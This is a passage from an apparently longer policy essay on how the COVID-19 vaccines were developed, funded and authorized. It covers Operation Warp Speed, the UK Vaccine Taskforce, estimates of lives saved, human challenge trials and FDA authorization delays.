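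Companies also saved time in testing. They normally try a vaccine on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then thousands, and stop between phases to study the results and decide whether to keep spending. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the companies followed traditional practice with some changes, including overlapping some trial phases with each other and with animal studies.

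High infection rates also shortened the trials. A large vaccine trial ends when enough participants have fallen ill. In Pfizer's trial, 162 people in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group caught COVID-19. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine's efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95%. The 162 were about 0.9% of the placebo group, and the researchers had counted cases for an average of about six weeks per person. At a tenth of that infection rate, reaching the same count would have taken more than a year.

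In May 2020, British cases were falling, and the Oxford team risked seeing too few infections in its trial to tell whether its vaccine worked. Adrian Hill, one of the team's leaders, put the chance of getting no result at 50%. The team also ran trials in Brazil and South Africa, where the virus was spreading faster.

### How Operation Warp Speed worked

A company normally waits for trial results before it builds factories, because the factories may be worthless if the vaccine fails. Operation Warp Speed, which the US government set up in the spring of 2020, paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. This at-risk investment is why there were millions of doses to give out in December.

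Operation Warp Speed was a partnership between the US health and defense departments. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, led the scientific side, and General Gustave Perna, an army logistics specialist, ran supply and distribution. The program backed six main candidates using three technologies. Two were mRNA vaccines. Two were viral vector vaccines, which use a harmless virus to carry the genetic instructions for the spike protein into cells. The other two contained the spike protein itself.

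The table gives the first large order for each vaccine, as announced in 2020. The later figures come from GAO's *COVID-19* (2022).

| Company | Technology | First large order | Doses contracted by October 2021 | US status in January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, with BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion for 100 million doses | 600 million | Authorized December 2020, licensed August 2021 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.5 billion for 100 million | 500 million | Authorized December 2020 |
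| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | $1 billion for 100 million | 100 million | Authorized February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca, with Oxford | Viral vector | Up to $1.2 billion for 300 million | 300 million | Trial results, but no authorization |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion for 100 million | 100 million | Trial results, but no authorization |
| Sanofi, with GSK | Protein | Up to $2.1 billion for 100 million | 100 million | No final trial results |

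Some of these orders included money for development, and Moderna received nearly $1 billion in separate development funding. By the end of September 2021, the two departments had committed at least $29.8 billion, or about $90 per American. They had contracted for 1.7 billion doses, including 500 million from the three companies whose vaccines still had no US authorization in January 2022.

Officials could spend this money quickly, in part because they often used agreements that are exempt from many federal purchasing rules. Program officials told GAO that regular access to senior leaders, who were ready to review contracts as soon as they came in, cut months from the usual process. But the staff were stretched. The defense office that supported the program began with 10 to 12 people embedded in its teams and did not get permission to add about 75 more until around May 2021.

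Citeline's *How Operation Warp Speed Helps Clear Obstacles To COVID-19 Vaccine Production* reports that military personnel also filled quality-control jobs at vaccine makers.

### Why back six vaccines?

Suppose each vaccine candidate has a 30% chance of working and costs $2 billion to develop and manufacture. A company that expects to sell 100 million doses at $20 each would take in $2 billion if its vaccine worked. A 30% chance of that is worth $600 million, so the company would be foolish to spend the $2 billion before seeing trial results.

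A government's calculation is different because it counts the benefits to everyone. Suppose that having a vaccine early is worth $500 billion to the country. This figure is cautious, since the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion. If each candidate has a 30% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* works is 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

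| Candidates | Chance that at least one works | Gain from the last one added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $150 billion |
| 2 | 51% | $105 billion |
| 4 | 76% | $51 billion |
| 6 | 88% | $25 billion |

The expected benefit of the sixth vaccine candidate is about 12 times its cost, even though there is an 83% chance that at least one of the first five will work. On these numbers, a government should back 13 candidates.

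All six candidates targeted the spike protein, so their chances of success were not fully independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the spike is a bad target and every vaccine fails. If each candidate still has a 30% chance of success overall, the chance that at least one of the six works is 75%, compared with 88% if they were independent. Using three vaccine technologies protected the program against a problem with any one technology, but not against the risk that the spike was a bad target.

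Picking a single winner would have been difficult. Sanofi and GSK were among the world's most experienced vaccine makers, but their joint candidate was the slowest of the six. Merck, which was similarly experienced, also received funding for a candidate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials*, and abandoned it in January 2021. An official who trusted only experienced vaccine makers might have passed over Moderna and BioNTech.

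Operation Warp Speed was lucky that two vaccines were about 95% effective. But judged by what was known at the time, it deserves credit for backing several candidates, which would have been the right decision even if all of them had failed. It also dealt with an obstacle that Yudkowsky describes, in which nobody who could make an improvement would gain by making it. Companies had little reason to build factories early, so the government gave them an incentive to do so.

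### Pfizer's route

Pfizer turned down federal money for development and paid for its own trials and factories. Since its vaccine was also the first to finish development, Warp Speed may have made little difference to the date of the first vaccination.

But Pfizer did have some government support. Its July 2020 contract with the US government promised $1.95 billion on delivery of 100 million doses, provided that the FDA authorized the vaccine. Pfizer still bore the risk that the vaccine would fail, but it had a buyer if the vaccine succeeded. The German government also gave BioNTech up to €375 million.

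Pfizer could afford to lose $2 billion, but Moderna could not have paid for a 30,000-person trial and a network of factories by itself. Moderna made nearly half of the doses Americans received through March 2021. Warp Speed's main achievement was therefore probably to increase supply in the first months and to insure against the failure of Pfizer's vaccine.

### The UK Vaccine Taskforce

Britain had a similar but smaller program. The Vaccine Taskforce began work in the spring of 2020 under Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who reported directly to the prime minister. By the end of the year it had arranged access to up to 357 million doses of seven vaccines, more than five doses for every resident.

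Hallett's *Module 4 Report*, which covers vaccines and treatments, was published on 16 April 2026. In her statement, she calls vaccines and treatments "two of the success stories of the pandemic", in contrast to her criticism of the lockdown decisions and the testing system. She credits the Taskforce, the government's willingness to fund vaccines at risk, existing research networks and a flexible regulator. She wants future governments to plan to do the same, including paying for a wide range of candidates knowing that some will fail.

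The European Union is a useful comparison because it had similar wealth and access to the same companies. It signed with AstraZeneca about three months after Britain reached a deal, and with Pfizer about four months after Britain did. By the end of March 2021, about 46% of people in Britain and about 12% in the EU had received a first dose. The gap came partly from Britain's decision to delay second doses and partly from AstraZeneca's failure to deliver what it had promised the EU.

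Quick spending by a small group does not always work this well. The British government also suspended normal purchasing rules to buy masks and gowns, and wrote off £8.7 billion of the roughly £12 billion it spent on protective equipment in the first year, partly because it had paid unusually high prices and some of the equipment was unusable. The Taskforce, by contrast, had specialists who could judge what they were buying, and trials tested every product before public use.

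Hallett also points out that a vaccine might not have come in time, or at all. Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested existing drugs on hospital patients, found that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths. By March 2021 the drug had saved an estimated 22,000 lives in the UK and a million worldwide.

Her five recommendations include setting up an expert panel to oversee Britain's readiness to develop, buy and manufacture vaccines, and giving regulators who monitor safety better access to patient data. Two others concern vaccine uptake, which was lower in poorer areas and some ethnic minority communities.

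Hallett's last recommendation is to reform the Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme, which pays people injured by a vaccine. The scheme pays a fixed £120,000, and only to people with a disability of at least 60%, so someone with a serious but lesser injury gets nothing. Hallett argues that a state that asks people to accept a vaccine partly to protect others should support the few people the vaccine harms.

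The UK government replied to all five recommendations on 16 October 2026, in the Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 4 report* (2026). Ministers promised to reform the payment scheme, according to Cedar News' *Covid vaccine compensation scheme set for overhaul after Inquiry criticism* (2026). Hallett warned more broadly that Britain must not allow the capability it had in 2020 "to wither". The US government has since cut its funding for mRNA vaccines.

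### How many lives did the vaccines save?

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known estimate of how many deaths the vaccines prevented. The study fitted a model of the epidemic to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, and then ran the model again without vaccines. Using excess deaths, it estimates that vaccination prevented 19.8 million of the 31.4 million deaths that would otherwise have occurred between December 2020 and December 2021. Using only officially reported COVID-19 deaths, it estimates that vaccination prevented 14.4 million.

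In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, John Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that the vaccines prevented about 2.5 million deaths up to October 2024, or one for every 5,400 doses, and that about 90% of the people saved were 60 or older (HealthDay, 2025). That is about 17 million fewer deaths prevented than in earlier estimates, according to The Washington Times (2025).

The gap between the two estimates is wider than it looks, because Ioannidis and colleagues cover almost four years and Watson and colleagues only one. Ioannidis and colleagues place 57% of the lives saved in the Omicron period, which began as Watson's year ended. That leaves about 1.1 million lives saved before Omicron, compared with Watson and colleagues' estimate of 19.8 million for roughly the same period.

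The two teams used different methods. Ioannidis and colleagues multiplied the number of vaccinated people in each age group by their chance of infection, their chance of dying if infected, and the share of those deaths that a vaccine prevents. They used lower fatality rates than many other researchers, and did not count people whom vaccines protected indirectly by slowing the spread. But the indirect effect can't account for most of the gap, since Watson and colleagues attribute 79% of the lives saved to direct protection.

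Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccines prevented 19.1 to 20.4 million deaths in their first year, but they assume that without vaccines people would have mixed just as much as they did in 2021, when many governments had relaxed restrictions because of the vaccines. Under that assumption, about 8 million more people would have died in rich countries in one year, or one in every 150 residents. If people had reacted to rising deaths as strongly as they did in 2020, they would have stayed home long before deaths reached that level. Watson and colleagues say they did not model such a reaction, so their range leaves out the largest uncertainty.

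Some evidence also suggests that 2.5 million is too low. Hallett cites a study estimating that vaccines saved about 475,000 people aged 25 or over in England and Scotland by March 2023. That would be nearly a fifth of Ioannidis's world total, in countries with less than 1% of the world's people. Another model, in *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign*, estimates that vaccines prevented more than 1.5 million deaths in just 12 countries by mid-November 2021.

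The true number is probably between the two, though nobody can say where with much confidence. If Watson's figure is too high because people would have protected themselves without vaccines, then the vaccines saved fewer lives but also spared people another year of isolation.

By either estimate, the vaccines were worth their cost. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) puts the worldwide cost of developing, making and delivering them at $79.4 billion, including $42.7 billion in advance purchases. It estimates a return of $60 to $809 per dollar, depending mainly on the value assigned to a life. The paper relies on Watson's model, but even if the benefits were an eighth as large, the lowest return would still be about $7 per dollar.

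### Was it enough?

A high average return suggests that governments could have spent more. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo et al., 2021) estimates that if the world could already make 3 billion courses a year (a course is all the doses one person needs), additional capacity would bring benefits of $576 to $989 per course. Governments were paying between $6 and $40 per course.

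More vaccine manufacturing capacity is valuable because it gets people vaccinated sooner. Suppose that 5 billion people need vaccinating and the pandemic initially costs the world $500 billion a month, falling steadily to zero as they get their doses. With capacity for 3 billion courses a year, vaccinating everyone takes 20 months and the world loses $5 trillion in the meantime. Capacity for 4 billion shortens this to 15 months and cuts the loss to $3.75 trillion. The extra capacity therefore saves $1.25 trillion, or $1,250 per course of annual capacity. This calculation ignores that countries vaccinate the people at highest risk first, which makes later doses less valuable.

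In May 2020, some of the same economists had publicly urged governments to spend far more, so the better option was known in time. It is less clear how much capacity money could have bought. Vaccine makers were short of trained staff and specialized materials, and a new plant can fail. The US government had paid to reserve space at a factory in Baltimore, where workers contaminated about 15 million doses' worth of Janssen's vaccine in early 2021. Warp Speed officials also told GAO that vaccine production is fragile, so output can fall below estimates. Still, at a benefit of several hundred dollars per course, extra factories would have been worth paying for even if most had failed.

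Delivery was another weakness. GAO's earlier summary, *Operation Warp Speed*, reports that the program originally aimed to have its first doses in January 2021 and eventually produce 300 million. It had the first doses several weeks early. But officials had also promised to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December, and only about 2.8 million had received a dose by 30 December. About 9.6 million more doses were in freezers or on their way to patients.

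State health officials had asked for $8.4 billion to prepare for vaccination but had received about $340 million by December. Congress approved more than $8 billion at the end of that month, after the doses had arrived. The delay in funding was odd because the government had committed over $10 billion to the vaccines themselves before knowing whether they worked. By April 2021, though, Americans were receiving about 3 million doses a day.

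Israel had given a first dose to about a tenth of its population by 1 January 2021. It is a small country with four health insurers that cover everyone and keep good digital records, so the US could not have copied its rollout exactly. Starmer (2026), then Britain's prime minister, likewise credited a universal health system with making it possible to reach the whole population.

### Late supply to poor countries

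COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to vaccinate 20% of people in the poorer countries it served by the end of 2021. WHO set a further target of 40% in every country. By 8 December 2021 about 69% of people in high-income countries had received a full course, compared with under 4% in low-income countries. Watson and colleagues count 41 countries below COVAX's target and 96 below WHO's.

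The shortfall in vaccination in poorer countries has been attributed mainly to limited supply. Rich countries had obtained a larger share of the doses, manufacturers had not met their obligations to COVAX, and some deliveries arrived unpredictably or close to their expiry dates. Many people also declined the vaccine.

Reaching WHO's target would have prevented about 600,000 more deaths, 200,000 of them in low-income countries, where it would have more than doubled the number of lives that vaccines saved. That is only 3% of the estimated 19.8 million deaths that vaccines prevented worldwide, partly because the model scales up each country's actual rollout, so most of the added doses still arrive late in the year. Delivering doses early in 2021, before the Delta variant spread, could have saved more lives.

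Leaders of rich countries had an obvious reason to vaccinate their own citizens first, and in early 2021 every dose they gave away made someone at home wait longer. More factories would have eased that conflict, which strengthens Castillo and colleagues' case for building them.

COVAX also depended too heavily on one supplier. It expected much of its early supply to come from the Serum Institute of India, which made the AstraZeneca vaccine under licence. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the Indian government held back exports to vaccinate its own people, and deliveries to COVAX did not resume until late November.

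## Human challenge trials

Pfizer's main trial took 15 weeks to show that the vaccine worked, largely because researchers had to wait for participants to catch the virus in everyday life. In a human challenge trial, researchers avoid this wait by deliberately infecting volunteers. Scientists proposed such trials for COVID-19 in March 2020, but the first did not begin until a year later, when several vaccines were already in use.

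### Why dozens of people can be enough

Researchers learn how well a vaccine works only from people who encounter the virus. Pfizer's trial needed roughly 18,000 people on placebo to record 162 COVID-19 cases among them.

Researchers could instead drip virus into the noses of 50 vaccinated and 50 unvaccinated volunteers. If 25 of the unvaccinated became infected, a vaccine that prevents 95% of infections would leave one or two infections in the vaccinated group. Even a vaccine that prevents only half would leave about 12, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred.

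A trial this small is very poor at finding side effects. If none of 50 vaccinated people has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. If none of 3,000 does, the rate is probably below 0.1%.

### The proposal of March 2020

*Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020) suggested replacing the last and largest phase of vaccine testing with a challenge trial. Researchers would first give healthy volunteers aged 20 to 45 increasing doses of the virus, until they found a dose that infected most volunteers without making them sicker than a natural infection would. They would then give about 100 new volunteers a vaccine or a placebo, expose them all to the virus, and isolate them while measuring how much virus each carried.

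If the vaccine worked, at least 3,000 more people, including older and sicker ones, would receive it in an ordinary study, mainly to check its safety. That study would take several months, so the plan would save much less time than the small challenge trial would by itself.

Eyal and colleagues argued that society already lets people risk their health for others, as volunteer firefighters do. They also argued that the net risk was low, because many volunteers would catch the virus anyway and would get better care inside the trial. The second argument depends on how far away a vaccine is. If volunteers have a 20% chance of catching the virus before they can be vaccinated, the trial still adds most of the risk.

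A campaign group called 1Day Sooner formed that spring to represent people who wanted to take part. One of its leaders, Josh Morrison, was a former corporate lawyer who had given a kidney to a stranger in 2011, according to the podcast Taboo Trades. More than 30,000 people had signed up online by the end of 2020. Signing up did not commit them to taking part, but finding 100 volunteers was clearly not going to be the obstacle.

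### The risk to volunteers

Advocates often compared the risk of taking part in a challenge trial with that of donating a kidney. Nix and Weijer reject the comparison in *Close Eneph?* (2020), but accept that both carried a risk of death of about 3 in 10,000. Later figures for both are lower. *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies*, an ethics paper from September 2020, gives a range for infected people under 30 that starts at 0.7 in 10,000. HealthDay's *Perioperative Mortality Low for Living Kidney Donors* (2024) reports that the risk for American kidney donors fell to 0.9 in 10,000 in the decade to 2022.

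*Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) reports that the British researchers put the risk of death for a healthy 30-year-old far lower, at 1 in 250,000. They used this figure when they chose volunteers and asked for their consent.

That figure probably understates the trial's risk. It comes from QCOVID, an algorithm that uses records from the first wave to estimate a person's chance of both catching the virus and dying of it. Only about 6% of adults in England had caught the virus by that summer, so the risk of death for someone certain to catch it was closer to 1 in 15,000, or 0.7 in 10,000.

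| Risk | Deaths per 10,000 people |
|---|---|
| Infection at ages 18–30, early 2020 estimate | 3 |
| Infection in a healthy 30-year-old, adjusted from QCOVID | about 0.7 |
| Kidney donation, 1993–2012 | 3 |
| Kidney donation, 2013–2022 | 0.9 |

So the comparison still holds for deaths, though the numbers on both sides are lower. The chance of at least one death among 100 infected volunteers was about 3% on the early estimate and 0.7% on the later one.

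Challenge trials also have a good safety record with other diseases. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* (2026) cites a review in which fewer than 0.2% of participants had a serious adverse event, and none died or suffered permanent damage. But these trials mostly involved infections that doctors understood better than they understood COVID-19 in 2020.

### Objections and replies

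Nix and Weijer object to the comparison with kidney donation mainly because doctors know what happens to donors decades later, while reports of lasting damage from COVID-19 were only beginning to appear. *Back to WHAT?*, another 2020 critique, argues that even COVID-19 researchers knew too little to volunteer responsibly. Supporters could reply that a trial would expose few people and follow them closely. That would limit the total harm, but volunteers still wouldn't know what risks they were accepting. This was the best argument against the trials, and it became stronger during 2020 as doctors learned more about long COVID.

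Doctors also had no rescue treatment, meaning a drug that reliably stops a mild case from becoming severe. *Viewpoint of a WHO Advisory Group* (Levine, Abdullah and colleagues, 2020) lists this among the reasons a challenge study would be daunting to set up. But researchers already infect volunteers with dengue and with rhinovirus, a cause of the common cold, and neither has a specific cure. Selecting healthy young people is the main way to keep the risk low.

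A vaccine that protects a 25-year-old may fail in an 80-year-old, so Levine and colleagues warn against simply extending results from young volunteers to older people. Eyal and colleagues proposed comparing the immune responses of older people in the 3,000-person study with those of the protected volunteers. This indirect evidence would have been weaker than evidence from an ordinary trial with older participants, but still enough to help choose which vaccines deserved a large trial.

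Preparing the virus also takes time. A laboratory has to grow a strain to the standard required of a medicine, and researchers then have to find a safe dose. Rosenheck reports that estimates in 2020 ranged from a few months to more than a year. Several institutions treated this delay as grounds for not hurrying, although it is a good reason to start early.

Nix and Weijer also feared that one death in a challenge trial could permanently damage trust in COVID-19 vaccines. The chance of a death was small, but the public might well have blamed the vaccine for harm done by the virus. Supporters could weigh this risk against the deaths that a faster vaccine would prevent. The objection was weaker in March 2020 than in December, when Nix and Weijer were writing, because by December ordinary trials had succeeded and there was much less to gain.

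### What WHO and US officials decided

WHO published guidance in May 2020. The working group behind it included both Peter Smith, one of the proposal's authors, and Charles Weijer, who later criticized the kidney comparison. A revised version, by Jamrozik, Littler and colleagues, in *Key criteria for the ethical acceptability of COVID-19 human challenge studies*, sets eight conditions:

- a strong scientific justification
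- potential benefits that outweigh the risks
- consultation with the public and experts
- coordination between researchers, funders, regulators and policymakers
- suitable sites
- selection of low-risk participants
- review by a specialized independent committee
- rigorous informed consent

Jamrozik and colleagues do not require a cure to exist before a trial begins, but they ask researchers to estimate how much sooner a vaccine would arrive and how many lives that would save. They would also exclude people whose high risk of infection results from social injustice, which limits Eyal and colleagues' idea of recruiting where the virus is spreading fastest. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes in *How ethically challenging are challenge trials* that the guidance neither endorsed nor rejected the trials.

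American officials were more doubtful. Matthew Memoli, who ran influenza challenge studies at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, raised the idea with Anthony Fauci's staff in early March 2020. In May the NIH director, Francis Collins, said it did not seem like the right path for the moment. Fauci asked Memoli to write a protocol in July, and in August announced a contract with a Colorado laboratory to produce the virus. Fauci called a challenge trial a "Plan C or D", to be used only if too little virus was circulating for ordinary trials.

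Pfizer and Moderna told Congress in July that they had no plans for challenge trials. Johnson & Johnson, which was further behind and worried that there would be too few infections to test its vaccine, paid for a challenge strain to be prepared in the Netherlands. Neither its strain nor the NIH's was ready in time to be useful. If infections had become too rare that autumn, as officials feared, challenge trials would not have been available as a backup.

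### The London study

By May 2020, Kate Bingham of Britain's Vaccine Taskforce had asked Garth Rapeport, a respiratory disease specialist, to bring together a group on challenge trials. That October, the government announced £33.6 million for the work. The first volunteers entered the study at the Royal Free Hospital in London in March 2021. The study aimed to find a dose that would infect people safely, for use in later trials, and did not test a vaccine.

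In a study led by Imperial College London, researchers gave 36 unvaccinated people aged 18 to 30 a dose of an early strain of the virus, about as much as a single droplet of nasal fluid contains when a person is most infectious. Two turned out to have developed antibodies before the exposure, so the analysis excluded them. Of the other 34, 18 became infected. Ben Killingley and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2022, and *COVID-19 human challenge study reveals detailed insights into infection* (O'Hare, 2022) summarizes them for Imperial.

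Sixteen of the 18 infected participants had mild to moderate symptoms such as a sore throat or a blocked nose. Thirteen lost some or all of their sense of smell, and three of them had not fully recovered it after 90 days. Nobody had a serious adverse event. With only 18 infections, though, the study could easily have missed a harm that affects one person in 20.

*Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* (2024) followed the volunteers for about a year. The infected group did slightly worse than the uninfected volunteers on tests of memory and thinking, although none of the infected group reported lasting problems. The groups were tiny, so this is weak evidence of harm, but critics had said nobody could rule out this kind of effect.

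Because the researchers knew exactly when each volunteer was exposed, they could observe the first days of infection, which other studies miss. Volunteers had detectable virus and early symptoms after 42 hours on average. The usual estimate for symptoms is five or six days. The virus appeared first in the throat but reached higher levels in the nose, which is a good reason for masks to cover the nose. On average, swabs still contained live virus nine days after exposure.

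The study also helps settle the argument over rapid tests. The tests missed some infections at the very beginning and end of their course, but tracked live virus well in between. Testing twice a week would have caught an infection before the person had produced 70 to 80% of their live virus. This supports Michael Mina's case for frequent testing, but the evidence came more than a year after regulators needed it.

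### Volunteers who already had immunity

By the time the researchers had a working method, almost everyone in Britain had some immunity. Jackson, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection*, therefore tried to infect 36 young adults who had already had COVID-19, many of whom had also been vaccinated. They began with the dose used in London and raised it 10,000-fold. Five people had brief traces of infection, but nobody developed a sustained infection.

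Fourteen of the same volunteers later caught the Omicron variant outside the laboratory. Their immunity to the old strain did not reliably protect them against the new one, so laboratories testing current vaccines have to keep preparing new strains. Imperial College London's *COVHIC002 Participant Information Sheet* (2022) describes a plan to give vaccinated volunteers the Delta variant, which Omicron had already replaced.

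Imperial now leads MUSICC, an international project that completed its second year in May 2026. CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, pays for the project together with the European Union. MUSICC aims to test vaccines that act in the nose and throat and might stop people from passing the virus on. CEPI's *Global consortium plans coordinated human challenge studies* says that several sites will use the same methods.

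### How much time could a challenge trial have saved?

A country can keep quarantine rooms, a laboratory and an approved plan ready for challenge trials before a new virus appears. Only the strain, which can't be grown until the virus exists, and the dose would then remain to be settled. In *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, Tabarrok (2026) recommends preparing such protocols in advance.

If this had given researchers a tested dose of the virus by 27 July 2020, when Pfizer's main trial began, they would have had a result in mid-September, eight weeks before Pfizer's announcement. That timeline allows three weeks between Pfizer's two vaccine doses and another four for immunity to develop, for quarantine and for analysis.

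Vaccination would have started less than eight weeks earlier, because regulators also needed to know that the vaccine was safe. If they had wanted two months of data after the second dose, the first participants in the ordinary trial would have reached that point in mid-October. With time for enough others to reach it and for regulators to review the data, authorization might have come in early November, about a month sooner than it did. Companies had few doses to deliver by then, which reduces the value of that month.

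Moderna could have gained more, since it had settled on its vaccine design in January. A challenge trial in May or June could have shown whether the vaccine worked before the ordinary trial even began, and a large safety study could have started at once. That might have saved two or three months, but only if scientists had prepared a strain and found a dose in about four months. The British team took about a year to do this, although it was willing and well funded.

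Rosenheck concludes that challenge trials could hardly have sped up the first vaccines. This is true of the trials as institutions actually prepared them. Well-prepared trials could plausibly have saved about a month, and at most about three.

Challenge trials would have helped much more if the virus had been scarce, which slows ordinary trials but not challenge trials. They would also have been valuable for choosing quickly among dozens of other vaccines if the first ones had failed, and for comparing doses and vaccines directly.

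In the spring of 2020 nobody could rule out any of this, so the case for preparing was strong, even though the trials turned out not to be needed. If the pandemic cost the world $500 billion a month, a 1% chance of ending it a month sooner was worth $5 billion, roughly a hundred times what Britain spent. The case for infecting people was more finely balanced, but officials could have left that decision until the strain was ready. The clearest mistake was letting five months pass between Memoli's suggestion in March and the NIH's contract in August.

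Incentives may help explain the delay. Like the FDA with tests, the NIH had more to fear from a visible failure than from the unseen harm of waiting. Fauci and Collins also had a respectable reason for caution, because the NIH depends on public trust for all its other research. But growing a strain and storing it in a freezer does not put any volunteers at risk.

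## Authorizing the vaccines

Pfizer and BioNTech announced on 9 November 2020 that their vaccine worked, but nobody outside a trial could get it until a regulator authorized it. Britain did so after 22 days, the United States after 32 and the European Union after 42. By early December about 2,600 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19, and critics asked why the extra days were needed.

### From trial result to authorization

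| Date in 2020 | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | | FDA publishes its rule on safety follow-up | Rolling review begins |
| 13 November | Regulator sees the first efficacy results | | |
| 20 November | | Pfizer applies | |
| 23 November | Final data arrive | | |
| 1 December | Authorization, announced the next day | | Pfizer and BioNTech apply |
| 10 December | | FDA's advisers vote 17 to 4 in favor | |
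| 11 December | | Authorization | |
| 21 December | | | Authorization |

Regulators usually wait for a complete application before they start work. In a rolling review, a company sends data as it produces them, so the regulator can finish checking the factories and animal studies before the main trial ends. June Raine, who ran Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that a normal review takes about 210 days and this rolling review took 58. The rolling review needed more staff because reviewers often had to recheck earlier data when new results arrived. In mid-2020, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, the agency's laboratories began preparing to test batches of it, and they certified the first batch on the day of authorization.

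European regulators also used a rolling review, according to the European Commission (2020). They then granted a conditional licence, which requires the companies to supply more data, while Britain temporarily permitted the supply of an unlicensed vaccine. Britain was still under EU medicines law and relied on an emergency exception that other European governments could have used.

FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn said that the agency also reviewed data as they came in but took longer because it reanalysed the raw trial data. The BMJ's *White House demands to know how UK approved vaccine before FDA* (2020) points out that FDA rules did not require the agency to hold its 10 December public meeting of advisers before granting an emergency authorization. Hahn worried that a hasty decision would put people off the vaccine.

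The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020) reaches the same conclusion as the British review. By acting after Britain, the FDA learned that two people there had had severe allergic reactions soon after their injections, and the American instructions included a warning from the start. But Britain added its warning after authorization, and the FDA could have done the same.

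On 11 December the White House chief of staff told Hahn to authorize the vaccine that day or resign. According to the Anchorage Daily News article *White House orders FDA chief to authorize Pfizer vaccine Friday* (2020), the ultimatum moved the decision from Saturday morning to Friday. Hahn denied that pressure had affected the timing.

### Two months of follow-up

In its October rule, the FDA asked for a median of two months of safety data after the last dose, so at least half of the participants had to have been followed for that long. Krause and Gruber (2020), two of the FDA's vaccine officials, explained in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks, and that two months would also show whether protection faded almost immediately. The FDA normally wants at least six months of safety data before it licenses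 a vaccine, and WHO had proposed three months for emergency use.

Waiting longer reveals harms that appear late, but not very rare ones. About 19,000 people in the main safety analysis had received the vaccine, so a side effect that affects one person in 100,000 would probably not have appeared among them however long the FDA waited.

The companies had also planned to check the results once 32 participants had caught COVID-19. The FDA urged them to wait for more cases, and they agreed to wait for 62. While the FDA considered the change, the companies stored swabs without testing them, because confirming 32 cases would have obliged them to report the results under the old plan. The journal *Science* reports that they reached 62 cases on 3 November, the day of the US election, and had 94 by the time independent monitors saw the data on 8 November. President Trump accused the companies and the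 FDA of hiding the result until after the vote. Both companies denied this, and *Science* found no evidence for the accusation.

Thirty-two cases would have been enough to show that the vaccine worked. To pass, it needed an efficacy of at least 76.9%, or no more than 6 of the 32 cases in the vaccine group. A useless vaccine would do that well by luck about once in 3,700 trials. But an earlier result alone would not have led to an earlier authorization, because Pfizer could not meet the follow-up rule until the third week of November.

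### Counting the deaths from delay

Economists critical of the FDA argue that with vaccines, as with tests, the agency has more to fear from approving a bad product than from delaying a good one. Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023) says the people who die during a delay are buried in an "invisible graveyard". It adds that people without a vaccine turn to substitutes that nobody has to prove safe, such as closing schools and cancelling medical appointments.

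Suppose another day of waiting leads to *D* deaths and can be expected to prevent *S* deaths by uncovering some harm from the vaccine. A regulator who counts all deaths equally stops waiting when *S* falls below *D*. If deaths during a delay bring only a tenth as much blame as deaths caused by the vaccine, a regulator who responds to blame keeps waiting until *S* falls below *D*/10.

The hard part is estimating *D*. It can't be all 2,600 daily deaths, because most of those people would not have been near the front of the queue. For people who get the vaccine earlier, the number of deaths prevented is roughly

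people vaccinated × days earlier × daily risk of death × effectiveness.

About 1.3 million Americans lived in nursing homes that December, and roughly 800 of them died of COVID-19 each day. Their daily risk of dying from it was about 615 in a million, compared with 8 in a million for the average American. The table assumes that the vaccine prevents 80% of deaths. Ten days is the gap between the British and American decisions, and 21 days is the time the FDA took after Pfizer applied.

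| | 10 days | 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| All US deaths at 2,600 a day | 26,000 | 54,600 |
| Deaths prevented by vaccinating 1 million nursing-home residents earlier | 4,900 | 10,300 |
| Deaths prevented by vaccinating 1 million random Americans earlier | 60 | 130 |

A million people is plausible, since the first American shipment in mid-December contained about 2.9 million doses. Reaching them all quickly would have been difficult, and many early doses went to health workers, who were younger. If the ten-day delay affected only the doses already in stock, it therefore probably caused between a few hundred and 5,000 deaths.

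The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks this sort of estimate is too low. In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Math of FDA Delay* (2020), he argues that a slow rollout does not reduce the harm of delay. If everyone's dose comes a day later, each person goes unprotected for an extra day, and the total unprotected time added is the same as if everyone had been due a dose on the first day. His colleague Tyler Cowen explains in Marginal Revolution's *How many lives will be saved if the FDA had moved faster?* (2020) that this is true only if later approval delays the whole rollout. Some steps, such as training staff and finding freezers, start when a regulator approves the vaccine, but others, such as factory production, may keep to the same schedule regardless.

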